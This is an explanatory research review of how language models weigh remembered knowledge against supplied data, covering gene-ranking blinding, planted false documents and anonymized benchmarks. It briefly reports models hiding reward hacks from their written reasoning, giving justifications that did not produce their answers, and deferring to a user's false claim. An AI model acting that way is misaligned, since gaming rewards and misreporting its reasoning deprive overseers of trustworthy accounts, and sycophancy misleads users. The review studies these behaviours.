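A ranking made with names hidden may well be a worse basis for decisions, because some names carry real information, as the "-mab" ending does in drug names. Cuccarese advises hiding identity and leaving functional terms alone, but gene symbols often combine the two. DPP8 is short for dipeptidyl peptidase 8, which places the protein in a family of enzymes that cut up other proteins. Replacing the symbol with a code hides both the gene's reputation and the clue to its function, so if the ranking changes, the comparison can't show which mattered.

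An analyst could try replacing the gene's symbol with a label such as "enzyme, Gene 41", which keeps its function but hides its reputation. Cuccarese compared only fully named with fully coded tables and mentions partial blinding as an open question. All the experiments used Claude, and the same names might influence a model trained on different text more or less strongly.

### Eleven approved targets

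The cancer study comes closest to testing accuracy when it counts how many established drug targets each version ranked in its top 20s. Across the four cancers, 11 of the genes were already targets of approved drugs, and both versions included all 11. Cuccarese describes this as "identical recovery of validated targets".

The result shows that the model could find these genes without their names, since picking 20 genes at random from each 100 would find only about two of the 11. But 11 out of 11 is the highest possible score, so the named version could not have scored higher even if the names had made the model better at finding good targets. The test could have revealed harm from blinding only if the harm was fairly large. A method that finds each approved target 80 percent of the time would still find all 11 in about one attempt in twelve.

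Approved targets are also unusually easy to find. They are famous, so a model that sees their names might pick them without consulting the table. Cuccarese had tuned the scoring formula that chose the 100 genes on approved targets, so the shortlist already favored genes with similar figures. If Claude's table contained the same figures, the approved targets would tend to stand out even in the coded version. Both versions can therefore reach a perfect score without showing much about how the model judges a gene that nobody has yet tried to target.

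The named and coded lists differ in selection by only 26 genes, 13 found only on the named lists and 13 found only on the coded lists. None of the 26 is an approved target, and Cuccarese has no outcome for any of them.

### Checking a remembered fact

Claude's stated reason for putting KRAS first, its "proven therapeutic tractability", is a factual claim that an analyst can look up. The KRAS gene encodes a protein that signals cells to grow, and certain mutations leave the signal switched on. The G12C mutation puts the amino acid cysteine at position 12 of the protein, and a covalent inhibitor of the kind Claude mentioned forms a chemical bond with that cysteine. According to the review *KRAS Mutations in Cancers*, this made G12C the first form of KRAS that doctors could target in colorectal cancer.

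ONS Voice, a news site for cancer nurses, reported that in June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted accelerated approval to the G12C inhibitor adagrasib, combined with the antibody cetuximab, based on a trial with no comparison group. According to AACR's *KRAS Inhibitor Regimen Approved for Colorectal Cancer*, this was the first approval of a G12C inhibitor for any cancer outside the lung. A second combination, sotorasib with panitumumab, followed in January 2025.

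Both approvals cover only patients with advanced disease who have the G12C mutation and have already received standard chemotherapy. FDA (2025) reports a trial of sotorasib in 160 patients. Tumors shrank substantially in 26 percent of those on the approved dose and in none of those on standard treatment. The typical time before the disease worsened or the patient died was 5.6 months on the approved dose and 2 months on standard treatment. The trial did not show that patients lived longer, but it was too small to settle that.

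Few patients have G12C, the KRAS mutation that the drugs target. In *Evaluation of KRAS and NRAS mutations in metastatic colorectal cancer*, Kavgaci and colleagues found it in 359 of 10,754 patients in Turkey, and they cite an American study that found it in 238 of 6,477, which is between 3 and 4 percent in each group. Since 47 percent of the Turkish group and 50 percent of the American group had some KRAS mutation, the drugs target the mutation in about one in fourteen patients whose cancer has a mutated KRAS gene. The most common form, G12D, accounts for 30 to 40 percent of KRAS mutations in colorectal cancer, and the review describes it as still a major unmet need.

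Claude's remark is therefore true but limited. In a table with one row per gene, KRAS stands for all its mutations, so a success with one of the rarer ones raised the whole gene's ranking. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the analyst wants. A company looking for a target with established chemistry might agree with ranking KRAS first. So might a company that wants to treat the many patients existing drugs don't help.

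The table contained nothing about drugs, so the information in the remark must have come from training. This is more direct evidence of the prior's influence than a difference between two single runs. It is less certain whether the information moved KRAS up the list. The model could have placed KRAS first for another reason, such as how well known the gene is, and then given a reasonable argument for it, much as models in Khan and Bhuyan's experiments cited passages that had not produced their answers.

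An analyst could investigate by adding a column on existing drugs to the coded table. If "Gene 41" then rose to first, the drug information would be enough to explain the move without the name. The analyst would also have replaced a hidden influence with data that has a source and a date, and could state that the approvals apply only to G12C. If the gene stayed fifth over several runs, something else about the name would probably be responsible.

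A justification that mentions only the table's figures is much weaker evidence that the model used nothing else. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a model took reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The share of these hacks that the model did not mention in its written reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

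Demotions are harder to check than promotions. When a model raises a famous gene, its justification often includes a fact the analyst can look up. When it lowers an obscure one, the cause may be a lack of prior information about the gene, which leaves no fact to cite. An analyst who reads only the justifications will find the drugs cited for KRAS's promotion but may find no explanation for DPP8's demotion.

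Cuccarese treats KRAS as a case of an informative prior, but the changes in rank for PTEN and DPP8 look like the effect of a misleading one. PTEN normally restrains cell growth, and many cancers lose it. A higher rank for PTEN looks like a mistake because most cancer drugs work by blocking a protein, and blocking one that is already missing would do nothing. But cancers without PTEN can come to depend on other proteins that drugs do block, which a researcher might count in PTEN's favor.

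DPP8 might be easier to design a drug against because it belongs to the same enzyme family as DPP4, the target of a common group of diabetes drugs. But it might have no useful role in the cancer, since genes with impressive figures often fail in laboratory tests. Cuccarese's experiments are good evidence that names change a model's rankings, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The claim that the names made the rankings less accurate remains a hypothesis without laboratory results for genes like these two.

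## Experiments that plant false evidence: grounded answers that are wrong

Cuccarese had no known answers to score the rankings against. Other researchers alter a document so that it contradicts a fact they already know, then ask a model about that fact. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 and a researcher changes the year in its encyclopedia entry to 1952. An answer of 1952 is grounded but wrong, 1932 is correct but not grounded, and 1940 is neither grounded nor correct. Because the researcher knows both years, they can score grounding and correctness separately.

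Many of these studies also test the model without the document to see what answer it gives on its own. If it answers 1932 unaided but 1952 with the altered entry, the entry has displaced a correct answer. If it can't answer unaided, the document was the best source it had.

### Cancer trials with reversed results

Windisch's test with reversed abstracts follows this design. It used 250 cancer trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Two researchers had already judged whether each trial met its main goal. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 received five versions of each trial and answered "positive" or "negative". The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target, which is the false result in the last two rows.

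| What the model received | Target | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | Real result | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | Real result | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | Real result | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | Reversed result | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Title and abstract, result reversed, with the real DOI | Reversed result | 99 | 97 | 95 |

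The models gave grounded answers in 95 to 99 percent of the reversed cases. Because only two answers were possible, they were correct about the real trial in only the remaining 1 to 5 percent. They had apparently got their scores on the genuine abstracts in the same way, by reporting the result they were given, so their accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the abstract was true.

GPT-5.2 matched the reversed abstracts slightly more often than the genuine ones, possibly because the editing made the task easier. Windisch notes that abstracts don't always state which goal was the main one, and an edited sentence about that goal could be plainer than the original.

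Claude followed 99 percent of the abstracts edited to turn a success into a failure, but only 92 percent of those edited to turn a failure into a success. It may have memorized the results of some of the failed trials. It may also have detected an inconsistency in the abstract, since the researchers edited as little as possible and usually left the secondary results alone. Adding the real DOI lowered the 92 percent to 90, a difference of about two trials. Windisch takes the small drops for Claude and Gemini as a sign that identifiers occasionally compete with the text, but the models ran at their default settings, and ordinary variation could produce drops that small.

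The title-only scores are harder to interpret. Only 13 of the 250 titles needed editing when the result changed, so most did not reveal the result. A model that classified those 13 correctly and answered "positive" for the rest would score about 61 percent, well below the actual scores of 79 to 88 percent. The remaining accuracy could come from hints in the titles, such as the disease and the treatment, or from recognising well-known trials.

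Given only the DOI, Gemini answered "positive" for 55 percent of the positive trials and 25 percent of the negative ones, so the DOI also carried some information. To test whether this difference comes from memory of the trials or from the journal and year, Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same publisher and year. If invented DOIs worked as well as real ones, the accuracy would not come from remembering particular trials.

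### Measuring how far a document moves an answer

Some earlier work measured only the change in a model's answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a *persuasion score* for a context c, a piece of text placed before a question q:

persuasion = Σ p(a | c, q) · ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a, and the fraction compares each answer's probability with and without the context. The score is zero when the context does not change these probabilities, and it grows as they change more. The *susceptibility score* of a question about a person or place is the average persuasion score over many contexts, so it estimates how easily text can change the answer.

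Suppose a model gives Slovenia's capital as Ljubljana with probability 0.9 and Maribor with probability 0.1, and a false sentence swaps the two probabilities. The persuasion score is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. The score is the same if another model starts with 0.9 on Maribor and a true sentence moves it to 0.9 on Ljubljana. Neither formula includes the right answer, so an analyst can't use either score to tell a correction from a deception.

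Du and colleagues used the scores to study familiarity, asking 122 kinds of question about real entities and about invented ones that could not have appeared in any model's training text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the real entities had significantly lower susceptibility for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). If larger models behave similarly, a table will be less likely to override a model's prior answer about a famous gene than about an obscure one.

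Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, added known correct answers to this kind of test. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, and altered the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts. A drug dose could range from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. The name "Bob Green" could become the believable "Rob Greene" or the absurd "Blob Lawnface".

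When a model's unaided answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 63 percent, and Claude Opus 31 percent. When only the document was right, the six models gave its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. Both cases are necessary because a model that ignored every document would reject all the false ones but also every correction.

Wu and colleagues also found that models followed a document less often when its error was larger or when they were more confident in their own answer. A model is therefore more likely to repeat a dose that is 20 percent too high than one that is ten times too high.

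Models from 2026 still defer to documents by default. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), Jeripity Venkata placed a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98 to 99 percent of the time. Many of the facts were obscure, so the models often would not have answered correctly even without the false sentence. But on the questions GPT-5.5 had answered correctly unaided, it still followed the false sentence 98 percent of the time when the prompt also restated its earlier answer.

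How the conflict is presented matters. Jeripity Venkata also showed the model its own answer as its previous turn in a conversation, then introduced the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude followed the false sentence on 95 percent of questions about obscure subjects but 72 percent of those about famous ones.

The instruction had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence every time. With the second, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed it 6 to 12 percent of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 51 percent and DeepSeek V3 71 percent.

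A model that rejects a false sentence in a document can still answer incorrectly, because if it falls back on its memory, it will often make an error of its own. With no document, GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent of the full set of questions correctly and Claude answered 52 percent.

Telling a model to answer from memory may also fail when the document is more convincing. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested GPT-5.2 on questions that called for the model's own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2 percent without a conflict, 71.8 percent beside an implausible false passage, and 33.7 percent beside a plausible one.

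### A large conflict does not show which side is right

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) tested whether a large disagreement between a document and a model's memory gives an analyst any hint about which one to trust. The questions were about linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. For each question, they changed only the facts they supplied, so that the key fact was correct, missing, wrong, or present in both a correct and a wrong version. They also recorded the model's answer when it was given no facts.

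They then examined AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model further toward a document the more the document changes the model's predictions. It measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. When the supplied fact was wrong, the average divergence was 0.375 if the Llama model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The divergence was on average 0.069 higher with wrong facts than with right ones, so a large value is weak evidence that the supplied fact is wrong, but not that the model's own answer is any better.

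AdaCAD follows the document more closely when the divergence is large, so it does the most harm when the document is wrong. When the model knew the answer but was given a wrong fact, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70 percent of the time. The unmodified model did so only 20 percent of the time, mostly because it declined to answer. When the facts were right, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method.

Pham Van and Tran show that no fixed policy can escape this trade-off. Let f be the share of documents that are right, R a method's score on right documents and W its score on wrong ones. Its overall score is

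score = f·R + (1 − f)·W

which is a straight line in f. Each score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Methods that followed the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when those facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. A method with scores of 70 and −70 would average 56 if 90 percent of the documents were right, but −28 if only 30 percent were. The larger of the two models, answering from memory alone, was right about as often as it was wrong, so it would score close to zero in both cases. Following the document would be the better policy only if at least half the documents were right.

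The choice of policy therefore depends on f. Pham Van and Tran built a system that combines a user's estimate of f with a measure of how reliable the model's recalled facts are. When the estimate was accurate, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points, but the gains vanished where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Scoring the source and the truth separately

Altered documents usually concern one fact each, but a longer answer can contain several claims with different sources, some right and some wrong. Perez (2026) labels each claim separately in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*. Perez gave models a short statistical summary, drawn from open maps and population data, of the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi.

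In an example for Paris, "8,440 residents" is a correct claim from the summary, while "over 90 restaurants" misreads a figure of 79. The neighborhood's name, the Marais, is correct but comes from training. Perez labels a claim about three metro stations a hallucination because the summary doesn't support it. The restaurant and metro claims both count as errors, but an analyst would fix the first by checking how the model read the summary and the second by restricting what the model adds.

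The benchmark tests correctness only as far as the summary is accurate, because the summary takes precedence whenever it conflicts with the outside world. If a volunteer mapper had missed a supermarket, a model that correctly remembered it would lose a point for contradicting the map. Perez also labels external claims as hallucinations if nobody can verify them.

Perez then planted a false claim in the user's final question. The user praised the supermarkets within an easy walk, although the Chicago summary listed none. Llama-3.1-8B had noted their absence in its first two answers but accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Gemma-4 models scored 22.5 to 23 out of 30 for resisting such claims across the three cities, while the similarly sized Gemma-3-12B scored 4. Several models read the summary accurately but still failed to reject claims that contradicted it.

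Resistance across all the models fell from 65 percent of the maximum score in Chicago to 43 percent in Paris and 14 percent in Hanoi. The Hanoi claim was that hardly anyone lives in the Old Quarter, a commercial district, but the summary gave its density as about 40,500 residents per square kilometer. Perez interprets this failure as a model's prior overriding the data. However, several models had described the density correctly before the user made the claim, so deference to the user may explain much of the result.

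An answer can also be wrong when the model has all the evidence it needs. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that retrieve records of past conversations for an AI agent, and scored evidence retrieval separately from answer accuracy. An existing system retrieved all the necessary evidence for 68.8 percent of the questions, and their own system raised this to 92.8 percent. On the questions where the existing system had retrieved everything, about 7 percent of the answers were still wrong.

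Their system checks that each quotation appears in the record it cites, but not that the quotation supports the claim. If a user once wrote "I might move to Lisbon in May", a claim that the user moved there could include that exact quotation and still be false.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted errors a step earlier, in the data behind a prediction. They trained small neural networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a type of brain hemorrhage, then asked language models to explain what the networks had learned. One network learned from records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Its predicted odds of death for these patients were about a fifth of those predicted by a network trained on complete records.

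GPT-6 Astra found the distorted group in all six runs in which it had a tool for running calculations. Its finding correctly described the network, but the patients' risk was not actually low. Astra found the group by looking for predictions that the patients' other characteristics did not explain, and a real protective effect could look the same. Somebody would have to check the death records to tell a distortion from a real effect.

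Astra also described the networks' noise faithfully. In networks with no planted relationship, it listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run. These were small but real features of the networks, and Astra reported their sizes correctly. However, they did not exist in the simulated population. Repeating the training did not reliably remove such errors. Three networks trained on different samples of the same simulated patients shared an interaction between two laboratory values that was absent from the population.

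### The answer the user wants

Whether Astra's reports were right depends on whether the user wanted to know about the network or about patients. The same distinction applies to any document that contains false information. A lawyer who asks what a contract requires wants the terms as written, including any mistakes, while a doctor who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the true one, even if the reference page has a misprint.

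Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, made this choice part of the test by giving five models the same questions and documents under two instructions. The strict instruction was to answer from the document. The truth instruction was to treat the document as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer. When a document was false, the document's answer counted as right under the strict instruction and wrong under the truth instruction.

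The models followed the strict instruction to give the document's answer much better than the instruction to give the true answer. On a set of altered facts called CounterFact, Qwen2.5-14B gave the document's answer 100 percent of the time under the strict instruction. Under the truth instruction, it answered correctly only 36 percent of the time, although it had answered 93 percent correctly with no document. Across all the models and false documents, answers under the truth instruction repeated the document's error 57.9 percent of the time and were correct 25.8 percent of the time.

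Jin and colleagues propose a method that changes the model's probabilities as it writes. It runs the model on the user's original prompt, on a prompt that demands the document's answer, and on prompts without the document. It then combines the results:

final probability ∝ p(original) × [p(document) / p(memory)]^λ

A positive λ moves the answer toward the document, and a negative λ moves it toward memory. Suppose the only possible answers are the document's false one and the true one. The true answer has a probability of 0.4 under the original prompt, 0.1 under the document prompt and 0.8 from memory. Its final probability rises to 0.8 with λ = −0.5 and falls to 0.1 with λ = 0.5.

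The method sets λ based on how strongly the two sources disagree, how concentrated each source's probabilities are, and the user's instruction. It starts with a 0.9 probability of trusting the document under the strict instruction and 0.3 under the truth instruction. For Qwen2.5-14B on CounterFact, it raised accuracy under the truth instruction from 36 to 89 percent and kept the strict score at 100.

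When the documents were right, accuracy under the truth instruction fell for every model, by up to about 7 points. Jin and colleagues chose the value of 0.3, and a user whose documents are nearly always accurate would want a higher one. The model learns from the instruction what the user wants, but not how often the documents are right.

Whether the answers in Windisch's results count as correct also depends on what the user wants to know. The question in the prompt was whether the trial had met its main goal. Taken literally, that question is about the trial itself, so nearly all the answers to the reversed abstracts were wrong. But a librarian sorting abstracts by their reported results would count the same answers as right.

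If an analyst wants only what the supplied data support, the model makes an error whenever it replaces the data's answer with a remembered one, even if the remembered answer is true. Measuring prior influence can therefore reveal when a model has failed to follow strict instructions. The same replacement may introduce an error or correct one if the analyst wants the truth.

### How ordinary conflicts differ

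Planted conflicts are usually more obvious than the ones an analyst encounters. Windisch describes the reversed abstracts as direct, conspicuous contradictions and notes that users may instead supply incomplete or subtly contradictory evidence. An abstract also usually states the answer in a sentence, while a table of 100 genes doesn't name the best target. The model has to decide how much each figure matters, which gives its prior more opportunity to influence the answer. The 95 to 99 percent agreement with reversed abstracts is therefore weak evidence that a model would follow a gene table just as closely.

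A stark conflict can also make a false document easier to reject. Some of Jeripity Venkata's random substitutions were absurd. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul, which a model can reject without knowing who the father is. A believable error can't be rejected on those grounds, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models accept small errors more readily than large ones. Realistic conflicts could therefore increase the prior's influence in one task and reduce it in another.

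Jeripity Venkata cites a finding by Hagström and colleagues that results from artificial conflicts do not reliably carry over to real retrieved documents. Wu and colleagues deliberately filled their test with errors, and they warn that the rates at which models fail on it do not estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary use. That also depends on what proportion of real documents are false, and an experimenter who plants errors sets that proportion in advance.

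## Benchmarks with known answers: where the prior helps and where it misleads

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers, so a researcher can hide the names in the questions, score the model again, and see whether its answers became more or less accurate. Cuccarese's comparison of gene rankings could not show this. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, ran this test on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. They wanted to know how much accuracy users lose when they remove personal details from a request to protect their privacy.

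### Eleven benchmarks without the names

Software replaced each name with a category and a number, so that London became "LOC-1" and Berlin "LOC-2" throughout a question. Five models answered both versions of each question, and the software put the original names back into the answers before scoring. All five date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. The table gives scores for five of the benchmarks, first with names and then with codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

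| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Teuken-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.53 → 0.31 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
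| MUSR (multi-step reasoning about long texts) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.45 → 0.51 |

Most scores fell, except on TruthfulQA, where four models improved and GPT-4o mini lost only 0.01, or about five questions. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in these questions trigger false associations from training, which the codes prevent. If so, the prior was misleading the models, though the smallest changes could easily be due to chance.

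Replacing names with codes must have removed something besides the prior, so the loss of almost half the marks on RGB can't be due to the prior alone. RGB supplies documents to answer from, so a model should need its memory less there than on MMLU-Pro, yet scores fell much more on RGB. MUSR texts mention names nearly as often as RGB texts do, but MUSR scores hardly changed.

Deußer and colleagues also conclude that stronger models rely more on specific names, because Qwen's average score fell by 6.9 points and Teuken's by only 2.3. But Teuken scored almost zero on two benchmarks even with the names, so its scores on those could hardly fall.

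### Damage to the question

One question gives the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today and asks what happened. The software hid both amounts, which GPT-4o mini could not have recalled from memory, and the model wrongly concluded that the euro had fallen. Another question asks which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. With "Europe" hidden, the question no longer has a definite answer, and the model replied with an empty placeholder for the country.

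In a question about solar eclipses, the software replaced the Earth's and the Sun's names with codes but not the Moon's, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The coded question was harder but still answerable, because a careful reader could work out what the codes stood for.

Damage to a question can also raise the score. In a medical question, the software turned three of the four answer options into codes. The model had previously chosen D but then leaned toward A, the only option left readable, and received full marks. Deußer and colleagues call the improvement a coincidence. The full marks look like an error, though, because they list C as the correct answer. In a question about a Mars rover, the model chose D both times but received credit only when it wrote the letter alone.

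A fall in score therefore combines three quantities:

fall = help the prior gave − harm the prior did + damage to the question

A 5-point drop could mean that the prior had been raising the score by 5 points, or that it had been lowering the score by 5 points and the codes lowered it by 10.

Deußer and colleagues' comparison of ways to hide names gives some idea of how much the choice of method can lower accuracy. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered codes but 0.52 when the same blank marker replaced every name. Both methods prevent the model from using what it remembers about the names, but the blank markers also make it impossible to tell one person from another, which probably explains most of the difference. Telling the model that the text was anonymized didn't help.

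*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a computer system should behave so that software can check the design for errors. Replacing the identifiers in 111 tasks with random names reduced Claude's share of correct answers from 28 to 18 percent, which looks like a loss of memorized solutions.

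But the checking software required exact names, and in 78 of the tasks the description left out at least one of them. Claude could sometimes guess a conventional name such as "TypeOK", but not its replacement, "Octvcq". When Bisharat and colleagues ignored the names and graded only how the specifications behaved, Claude's score fell by only about 3 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5's did not fall at all.

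They also trained copies of two smaller models on different halves of the tasks. On the half that a copy had not seen, new names still lowered the score by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma, although the Gemma result could be due to chance. Unfamiliar names can therefore make a task harder even when the model has not memorized a solution.

Replacing real names with realistic invented ones lowers accuracy less than replacing them with codes. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They made ten fictional versions of every text by changing the names, dates and numbers, with rules that kept events in order and made totals add up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7 percent on the real texts and 92.3 percent on the fictional ones. All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning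 questions whose answers had changed.

Only 1 to 3 percent of the models' mistakes on reasoning questions about the fictional texts repeated the real answers. This share should be much higher if the models had been recalling those answers, so familiar content evidently helps them in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues could not identify. Unfamiliar names are probably not the whole explanation, because only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same.

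Accuracy was lowest when about half of the names and numbers were replaced, and it partly recovered when all of them were. A half-fictional text contains false statements about real people and places, which conflict with what the model remembers. This is a reason to be cautious about blinding only part of a table, although the names left in such a table would still have their true figures.

### When the data settle the answer

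If the supplied data completely determine the answer and the model reads them without error, the prior cannot improve the answer. The term s in the break-even condition is then zero, so any weight on an inaccurate guess makes the answer worse.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to decode words one letter at a time. The cipher moved each letter one place forward in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", the model correctly wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then gave the decoded word as "infield" instead of "infidel".

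Models write in tokens, which are often longer than a letter. The right answer began with the token "inf", but Llama wrote the more common "in" followed by "field", even though it had just decoded the letters.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two similar tasks: counting a row of identical letters and forming an acronym from the first letters of several words. As remedies, they tried adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" and training the model further on examples of the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives results for training that changed just one of the model's 32 layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation.

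| Task | Original model | With the instruction | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | 31.9 | 34.5 | 99.4 |
| Counting letters | 11.5 | 49.2 | 72.3 |
| Acronyms | 12.8 | 46.3 | 99.9 |

The instruction helped a lot with counting and acronyms but barely with the cipher. Further training helped more on all three tasks, and the model could not have memorized the test answers because none appeared in the training examples.

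Zhang and colleagues argue that the model already had the information it needed but its prior interfered. The "infidel" example supports this strongly, since the right letters were in the model's text. The effect of training is weaker evidence, because thousands of examples may also teach a skill. Training also produced a smaller improvement on multiplication, where the prior should have little influence.

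Even in these tasks, the prior can produce a correct answer. Llama's counts were often multiples of ten, so it did well on rows of 20 or 30 letters but got most other lengths wrong. A preference for real words could also correct a decoding error, such as by turning "zoolpgy" into "zoology". If the model has read the data correctly, however, the prior can only do harm.

Later models make similar mistakes less often. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, did much better than its predecessors on many such tasks, but was still less accurate when the right answer was improbable text. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity. One model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, then rejected it on the grounds that a number of feet cannot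 be negative, and gave 20, the answer to the original problem.

The format of a question can have the same effect. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models on plain questions that were written in the style of riddles but contained no trick. On average, the models treated about half of the questions as if they had one. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the questions literally, while each of the other models treated more than a third of them as trick questions.

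### Stored facts and crude leanings

Llama's "infield" came from a general bias toward common text, but the answer of 20 may have come from memorizing a specific published problem. This difference matters to an analyst deciding whether to trust a prior.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to make ten kinds of comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer, which mountain is higher or which city has more people. They also asked for each figure separately, such as each river's length. Comparing a model's own figures would have given the right answer substantially more often than the model did when it chose directly. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance.

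To see what the models followed instead, Lehmann and colleagues selected pairs in which three clues each pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of one another. The order of mention had the strongest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favored. Models were about 10 to 25 percent more likely to be right when the larger item was the more famous one. The weakest clue was how closely a name was associated with words such as "longest", which made a difference of about 5 to 15 percent.

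The largest models relied on their own figures more when those figures were accurate, but the smallest showed no such pattern. Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points. In some of that reasoning, though, a model picked an answer and then produced figures to justify it instead of making a real comparison.

A prior contains both stored facts, such as the length of the Nile, and crude leanings, such as a preference for whatever is famous or comes first. Suppose a model correctly answers that the Nile is longer than the Danube but can only guess when the rivers are called "River A" and "River B". The names clearly influenced the answer, but the model may have either compared two lengths it knew or picked the more famous river. A score for prior influence would be the same in both cases, even though a model that picks the more famous river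 would also wrongly choose the Thames over the Lena, a Siberian river more than ten times as long.

Blinding removes both the model's stored knowledge of a river's length and the influence of the river's fame. It does the same for genes, but it doesn't remove the effect of order. Following Lehmann and colleagues, an analyst could separately ask the model what it knows about each gene and check whether those facts justify the ranking. A famous gene that rises in the ranking without any supporting facts is more likely to have benefited from bias.

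A model's prior is easiest to measure on questions with no right answer. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, but each model had its own clear preferences. These preferences can't be used to judge accuracy, because there was no right answer to score against.

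Larger commercial models also lean toward famous answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept 874 multiple-choice questions and their right answers fixed but changed how famous the wrong options were, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models from 2025.

| Wrong options | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
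|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| All more famous than the right answer | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| All less famous than the right answer | 67.3 | 64.6 |

Every version required the same facts to answer, so the models' knowledge can't explain the differences in accuracy. The prior lowered accuracy by about 7 points when it opposed the right answer and raised accuracy by about 2 points when it agreed.

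The evidence from smaller open models is less clear. Abdallah and colleagues selected questions that five such models had answered correctly without any options. When the wrong options were more famous, the models got only 52 percent of these questions right, though part of that drop may come from the multiple-choice format. On the full set of questions, famous wrong options did not generally lower the models' scores, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 29.3 to 33.6 percent. A famous name that has nothing to do with the question may be easy to rule out.

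Researchers can't always tell whether a model is recalling a memorized fact or following a general tendency. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. When the researchers removed some of these, three leading models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the remaining examples. The models might have memorized the published solutions, or they might have filled the gap with patterns from widely spoken languages. The researchers leave that question to later experiments.

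### What predicts whether a prior helps

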